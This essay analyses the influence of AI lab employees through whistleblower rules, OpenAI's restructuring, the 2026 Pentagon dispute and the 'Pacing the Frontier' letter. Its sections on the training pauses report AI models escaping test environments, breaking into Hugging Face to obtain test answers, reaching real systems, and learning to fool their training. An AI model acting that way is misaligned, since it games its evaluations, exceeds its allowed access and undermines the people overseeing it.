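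1. A company would not use any agreement to stop people from criticising it over risks, and would not punish them by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism and let staff take concerns about risk to the public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
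4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle two weeks earlier. The fourth was a much larger demand, because it would have let employees decide, in some circumstances, that the public needed to know something the company wanted to keep secret. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate" was needed and that employees could already raise concerns, including through an anonymous integrity hotline. A company hotline fell well short of the second principle, because the signatories wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

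The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Unlike the employees who signed the 2023 letter against the board, they had neither Altman's support nor a job guarantee from Microsoft. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at a frontier lab.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. The objection was reasonable, although the signatories' confidentiality agreements explain some of the vagueness. People did begin to say more. Saunders, who had given no reason for leaving in February, told The New York Times that he had not joined OpenAI to release things first and fix them afterwards.

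### Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring

The next big dispute was about who would control OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have sidelined its nonprofit board. On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Right to Warn group for free, filed the motion.

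One of the twelve, Todor Markov, had moved to Anthropic. In a declaration that Fortune quoted, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them. The old exit agreement would have barred anyone who signed it from saying this publicly.

Less than two weeks later, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Steven Adler and Gretchen Krueger, all former OpenAI employees, joined academics and others in an open letter called "Not For Private Gain", according to Fortune. The group also sent it to the nonprofit's directors. In early May the nonprofit's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. By then OpenAI had held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and could each have blocked the plan.

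The final settlement that October was a partial victory for the critics. OpenAI had to accept about 20 requirements meant to keep it to its charitable purpose. It now describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by a nonprofit. But investors' profits are no longer capped. Under the old rules, any return above a set limit, as much as 100 times the original investment, would have gone to the nonprofit. The overlap between the company's board and the nonprofit's also weakens the nonprofit's control.

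The former employees probably helped, but it is unclear how much. The attorneys general were already examining the plan and, unlike the former employees, had the legal power to stop it. The former employees could add first-hand testimony about how OpenAI had used its nonprofit mission to recruit them. Two watchdog groups also used insider accounts, along with legal documents and press coverage, to compile a critical report called "The OpenAI Files" in June 2025 (Nolan, 2025). Musk's claims failed in court in 2026 despite testimony from former staff.

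### Whistleblower law

Kokotajlo had little legal protection in 2024. Ordinary whistleblower rules protect people who report illegal conduct, and most of what worried him was legal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

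California has since passed SB 53, a frontier AI law that protects some whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues read the law as covering a safety warning only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had also narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who finds a serious fault in a model may not know whether it could injure more than 50 people, and would have to take a legal risk to report it.

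Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to private AI companies. Employees would only have to reasonably believe that the danger existed, and could report it inside or outside the company. The bill would also void clauses that force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

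None of these proposals had become law by September 2026. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations listed mandatory standards, independent evaluations and respect for state laws as their minimum. They mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved attention.

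Legal protection would probably change what some employees do. Kokotajlo told Patel that for people like him it matters a great deal whether talking to the government is legal, regardless of whether companies are penalized for retaliating. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and the company denied that the two were connected.

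Even Grassley's bill would do little about disputes over compute. Former employees can now discuss a shortfall like the Superalignment team's with less risk to their equity, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. But a broken promise of compute may not count as a "substantial and specific" danger, and protecting the person who reports it would not require OpenAI to provide the compute.

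## The 2026 staff letter on military use of AI

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together for well over a year before their dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than its commercial customers, such as permission for offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI kills people without human oversight. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see directly how the military used Claude.

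In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage, and might also use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

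Amodei refused on the Thursday. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave the company's reasons: current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Amodei had also told the Pentagon by email that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not rule out such surveillance.

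On Friday afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) reported. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

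### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. As the deadline approached, employees of both companies published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

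The signatories also wanted staff at each company to know what staff at the other thought. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

That reasoning depends on what the companies want. If Google and OpenAI would each refuse as long as the other did, because each fears being punished alone, reliable information about the other could be enough to make both refuse. But if either would take a contract its rival had turned down, it would learn from the same information only that the contract was available. The letter was also better evidence about employees than about the executives who would sign a contract. And xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already agreed to classified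 work that week, so the Pentagon would have had a supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

The number of signatures rose quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February, and The Decoder's early count was 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* then reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) put the count at 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI by 28 February. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 in total by 10 March, and the total later approached 1,000. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, checked that signatories were current employees. About half of the early signatories signed anonymously.

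The 93 people from OpenAI were about 3% of its staff, whereas 97% had signed the 2023 letter to bring Altman back. They did not threaten to resign, and no other company had promised to hire them all. They also had some reason to think a threat was unnecessary. Altman told staff that same Friday that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and said publicly that the Pentagon should not be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act.

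More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini, Google's main model. Some Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Staff at rival labs wrote jointly again in July 2026, this time about the pace of AI development.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the Friday of the deadline, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had rejected.

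OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But its contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that applied regardless of the law or Pentagon policy. OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was made, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

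OpenAI also relied on technical controls. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, it would operate its own safety filters, and its staff with security clearance would stay involved. These controls could give OpenAI a way to detect misuse, which Anthropic had lacked. They would work only if OpenAI was willing to confront an important customer about any misuse it found.

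The surveillance terms were weaker at first. They prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could allow monitoring with some constraints. They also did not mention personal data that the government buys from companies. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal. The Decoder reported that customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store.

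On Monday 2 March Altman admitted that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. He posted a message, first written for staff, with new clauses that prohibited the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance, including through commercially acquired data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The two sides had agreed on the changes but not yet signed them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

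Employees probably helped bring about this change, but OpenAI was also losing customers at the time, and the Pentagon was willing to accept the new wording. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave open what happens when a system collects information about Americans as a by-product of other work. OpenAI did not publish the whole contract. According to the San Antonio Observer, Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told NBC News that he had reluctantly concluded that the provision on intelligence agencies did not exist.

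OpenAI said that the US military needed strong AI models and that the company had wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's Project Maven contract, under which the Pentagon used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They won an end to the contract, and Google also published a set of AI Principles and said that it would not develop technologies designed to cause harm, or ones that enabled surveillance in violation of international norms.

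In April 2026, with Google close to a new Pentagon deal, more than 560 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, the signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from Google DeepMind. They warned that Google's AI, if used on classified systems, could contribute to autonomous killing or mass surveillance without employees finding out. Their demand went further than the February letter's because it would have ruled out harmless classified work too.

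Google made a deal anyway, so its reluctance to do this kind of work had ended within about eight years of the Maven protest.

In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by giving up one contract. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to classified work, and Google had seen what the government did to a company that refused its terms. Fewer employees signed in 2026 than in 2018, though the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many signers would have been hard to replace.

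### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, argued for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this episode to the data company Palantir and the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

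The concern behind this is reasonable, because an army that plans an operation around software needs to know that the supplier will not change or withdraw it midway. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces "operational uncertainty" when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic even on unrelated work, as Hegseth first tried to do.

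Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude. The judge also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The judge added that the Pentagon had kept negotiating afterwards and had said the two sides were "very close".

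On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that a supplier's good intentions do not matter, because the definition of the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

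On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse pointed out that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Staff leverage against a government

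The February signatories were trying to influence the government, a customer that did not employ them and could punish their employers. A lab that ignores its researchers may lose some of them, but one that ignores the government may lose a contract and its other business with defence contractors. It may also lose permission to offer a product, as Anthropic did in June when officials shut down its Fable model.

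The contract alone would not have given the Pentagon much power over Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million, which Josh You estimates was roughly what the company spent on compute every two days by the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a more serious threat. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They called the possible losses a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during an armed conflict.

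The Pentagon could also replace Anthropic fairly quickly. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI by June. By September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the deadline (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of uses it objected to and caused the Pentagon some delay and expense, but the Pentagon still got frontier AI on terms closer to those it wanted. This fits the view that competition limits what any one company can achieve by refusing.

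The appeals court's ruling, if it stands, also makes it riskier for other labs to give their staff what they want. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. An executive considering the limits in a staff petition would now have to weigh that risk as well as the value of the contract.

Researchers still have some influence, because the government needs new models as well as existing ones. The appeals court observed that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Defense Production Act might force a company to hand over its current model, but making unwilling researchers build a good successor would be much harder, especially if they could find other work.

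There is one report that staff affected the negotiations from inside Anthropic. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that researchers had "complicated" the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash. Curi gave no names and did not identify any term that changed. The report is plausible, because Anthropic had said publicly that it could not accept the Pentagon's terms in good conscience, and employees who believed this would have objected to a retreat. But Amodei had defended the two limits in public and in private before any such objections, so the staff may only have made it harder for management to abandon a position it had chosen itself.

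The position was also narrower than the dispute might suggest. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that contract records The Intercept sued to obtain show Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google and xAI, working closely with the military. Even after the designation, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost for as long as the Pentagon needed to replace it.

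## The 2026 staff letter on pacing AI and the training pauses

Employees of rival labs published another joint letter on 28 July 2026, this time about slowing AI down, five months after the one about the Pentagon. Some of their bosses signed this one too. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training, and two weeks later Anthropic said it had done the same. Some people in the industry concluded that the letter had worked.

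### What the signatories asked for

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text of the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which is a few sentences long. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow the whole field on purpose.

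The signatories' one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify the tools, but an obvious example would be a reliable way for outsiders to check what a lab is training.

The letter's signatories did not ask any lab to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". The request was modest enough for people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at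 OpenAI, also signed, and thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technological catastrophes, had asked for much more in a letter calling on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Lawfare explains that no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei says a pause would have achieved little in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

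One of the 2026 signatories' employers had already proposed something similar. In June Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. The company suggested a joint pause by labs in several countries, with compliance checks, and argued that one lab pausing alone would accomplish much less, according to Fudan University.

### Who signed

The number of signatures rose quickly and then levelled off. A 28 July copy of the public list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported more than 1,200 the same day. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August, and news reports in September still put it at just over 1,300.

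Just under a quarter of the people on the 28 July list were anonymous, compared with about half of the early signatories of the Pentagon letter. The July signatories had less reason to hide their names, since some of the most powerful people in their companies had also signed. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah signed, and together they are enough to decide how the co-founders' controlling share votes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed too, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Sutskever, Schulman and Leike, who had all left OpenAI in 2024, also signed. The only conspicuous absence Mowshowitz noticed among the large labs was Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

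OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed it. OpenAI wrote that AI development might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Staff and management were therefore not in dispute. The signatories threatened nothing and their employers had nothing to refuse, so the letter is little evidence of how much leverage staff have, though it is better evidence of what people inside the labs believe. Mowshowitz concluded from it that many of them expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow.

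Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, estimated what share of each company's employees had signed. He took the number of employees from LinkedIn and counted signatures on the letter's website on the evening of 28 July.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
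| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These shares almost certainly understate support among senior researchers. LinkedIn's totals include sales staff, recruiters and lawyers, while the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Mowshowitz writes that "a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed". The signatories include people who run training directly, such as OpenAI's pretraining systems lead and Anthropic's infrastructure lead. They may be among the little-known engineers whose absence would delay a training run, although none of them threatened to leave or stop work.

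The LinkedIn totals are rough. OpenAI's is more than three times its November 2025 staff count, and although the company has grown, outdated or incorrect profiles may explain some of the difference. On the older count, 350 signatures would be nearly 12% of the staff. Google's share could be too high, because the list does not separate Google DeepMind from the rest of Google, and some signatories worked outside DeepMind.

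### Whether the letter was too mild

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it was still "softpedaling". He objected first to the opening, which says that a much better future is possible but "not guaranteed". He said some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20%, and others at 90% or more. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

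Soares also thought that "emerging risks" was too vague. A member of the public might take it to mean models that break into other companies' computers, while a signatory might mean the end of humanity. He thought that mentioning security measures and oversight made the problem look manageable by ordinary methods, although neither would restrain a self-improving superintelligent system. But he welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time.

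Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft, but thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct. Harsher wording would have cost signatures, and he thought the organisers had been about as explicit as they could be without losing the senior people and the companies. Anyone who thought the world should prepare for a slowdown could sign, whatever they believed about extinction.

He is probably right that the wording helped, though naming extinction does not always deter executives from signing. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The statement did not require them to do anything. The 2026 letter's bigger weakness may be that its request has no deadline, budget or minimum standard, so a government could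 claim to support "an international effort" after a few meetings.

### What the labs paused

The table combines OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and later statements from both companies. A reinforcement learning environment is a practice task with a way of scoring the model's attempts.

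| Company | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | From just after the July incident; OpenAI cleared each kind of work separately | To contain the models |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To strengthen its research systems and extend monitoring |
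| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To get more evidence that its models were aligned |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | From 23 July; running again by 31 August | To add safeguards and better isolation |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | To build real-time monitoring |
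| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |

The incidents behind the summer pauses all happened during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test they were taking. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left the internet connection open. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with a Claude model on 4 August. OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed reinforcement learning that had rewarded models for cheating.

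Altman said OpenAI's largest training run was on hold while the company studied "various degrees of misalignment", as Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?*. Smaller training runs, other research and product work all continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

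The hold ended soon afterwards. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had "restarted" the large run on 28 August under stricter security requirements. A week later, it told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a new model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The two statements probably refer to the same run, because OpenAI had described the larger runs it was holding back as training for future versions of Astra.

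TechSpot noted that OpenAI never gave a starting date for the slowdown. If the hold on its largest and most ambitious training run began when the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident in the second half of July, it lasted five or six weeks. OpenAI then went ahead with the run. Astra was on the market by 9 September.

Anthropic's summer pause was also partial, and the company took longer to reveal it. It had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 21 August, Heath was still asking what would make Anthropic slow down. Anthropic had almost certainly paused some reinforcement learning by then, but it did not announce this for another ten days. Outsiders usually can't find out whether a lab has paused training until the lab tells them.

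The November delay was different because, according to Amodei, it was not due to any incident "or a credible concern that such an incident had occurred" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and tighter security around model weights than it could provide at the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to projects such as alignment.

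Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a real concession by that measure, but it is short compared with the extra year or two of alignment work that he estimated in September could greatly reduce the danger. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the training run would otherwise have started on time. The evaluators Anthropic has since let into the company are better placed to find out.

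### Why they paused

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, responded to the summer announcements with "Pacing the frontier success story?" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In an article on Coxon, Nolan writes that the companies paused partly in response to the concerns in the letter.

The dates are evidence against the letter being the main cause of the pauses. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, five days before the letter came out. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face incident. The day after the letter appeared, Mowshowitz cited a recent podcast in which Altman said OpenAI had at least partly halted work to deal with misalignment. The companies would probably have paused something that summer even without the letter.

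Anthropic had also slowed its own work earlier in the year, without an open letter or a public scandal. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was learning to fool its training process. In April it stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and reinstated those only after repairing them. At about the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

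OpenAI's own rules may have mattered more than its critics. In its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, the company had promised to pause development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of danger, so that it could work out further safeguards. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to reconcile with *Path to Astra*, where the company wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. But the threshold probably made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as before. Its promise of compute to the Superalignment team was not tied to any comparable threshold.

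The letter may have had more effect on how long the pauses lasted and how the companies described them. OpenAI used "pacing" in the title of its August announcement. Anthropic mentioned the letter in its announcement and promised to explain how the company would contribute to coordination. Amodei's essay followed in September. Executives who had signed the letter, or whose best researchers had, would find it awkward to restart a paused run quickly. This effect is plausible, but no public document shows that anyone extended a pause because of the letter.

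Staff pressure is also hard to separate from the executives' own views, because some people were on both sides. Pachocki signed the letter, helps to decide which research projects get compute, and then explained the pause to reporters. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because AI was helping to build AI, and that every lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He did not mention pressure from his staff, though a chief executive has an obvious reason to leave it out.

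A lab that paused voluntarily could also hope to avoid a longer pause imposed by the government. US officials had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks earlier in the summer and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. TechSpot asked how much a threat that Senator Bernie Sanders made the same day had influenced OpenAI. Sanders's threat cannot have started the slowdown, because OpenAI's technical staff had said at a conference the week before that they were slowing down testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The wider threat of regulation is harder to rule out as an influence.

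The incidents were probably the main cause of the summer pauses, with OpenAI's policy and fear of regulation adding to the pressure. The letter probably made a small difference. Anthropic's November delay looks more like a choice by its leaders, who had less of an excuse to pause and no longer had a rule that forced them to. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old safety policy included a commitment to pause development, but in February 2026 the company gave up its promise to do so unilaterally. Staff may well have argued for the delay in private, but the chief executive had already been calling for slower progress since September.

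The pauses also suggest that competition doesn't decide everything. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for weeks without an agreement, despite what Axios described as a consensus among AI's leaders that no lab could risk doing so alone. Neither company seems to have lost its position. Competition may still have kept the pauses short, since both companies restarted most of their work within weeks. Gizmodo accused the labs of paying "lip service" to a slowdown while they kept training and releasing models. Steven Adler, one of the former OpenAI employees who had opposed its restructuring, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

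One less noticed change gave some employees direct power over training. Under OpenAI's new rules, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to be crossing an important security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. A few people on call can therefore stop a frontier training run quickly. This is more power than any signatory gained by signing the letter, though the people on call cannot use it to object to the run itself.

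### From the letter to shared limits

The request to the government soon found some support in Congress. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed the letter on 4 August and called for mandatory rules. Four days before the letter, however, Microsoft and other companies had published a statement defending open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Willison counted 235 companies behind it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, which also endorsed the plan to make slowing down possible. The companies' campaign could make slowing down harder, because developers cannot take back open-weight models, which makes them especially hard for a government to control.

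The closest thing to an official answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). By 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January.

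The accord does part of what the signatories wanted, because auditors could eventually check whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down. But it is between one government and American companies, and the signatories had asked for an international effort. The White House made one international move that autumn, taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps governments react to an accident, but it does not let either country verify that the other has slowed down. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to any of this, since the Hugging Face incident had given officials a strong reason to act anyway.

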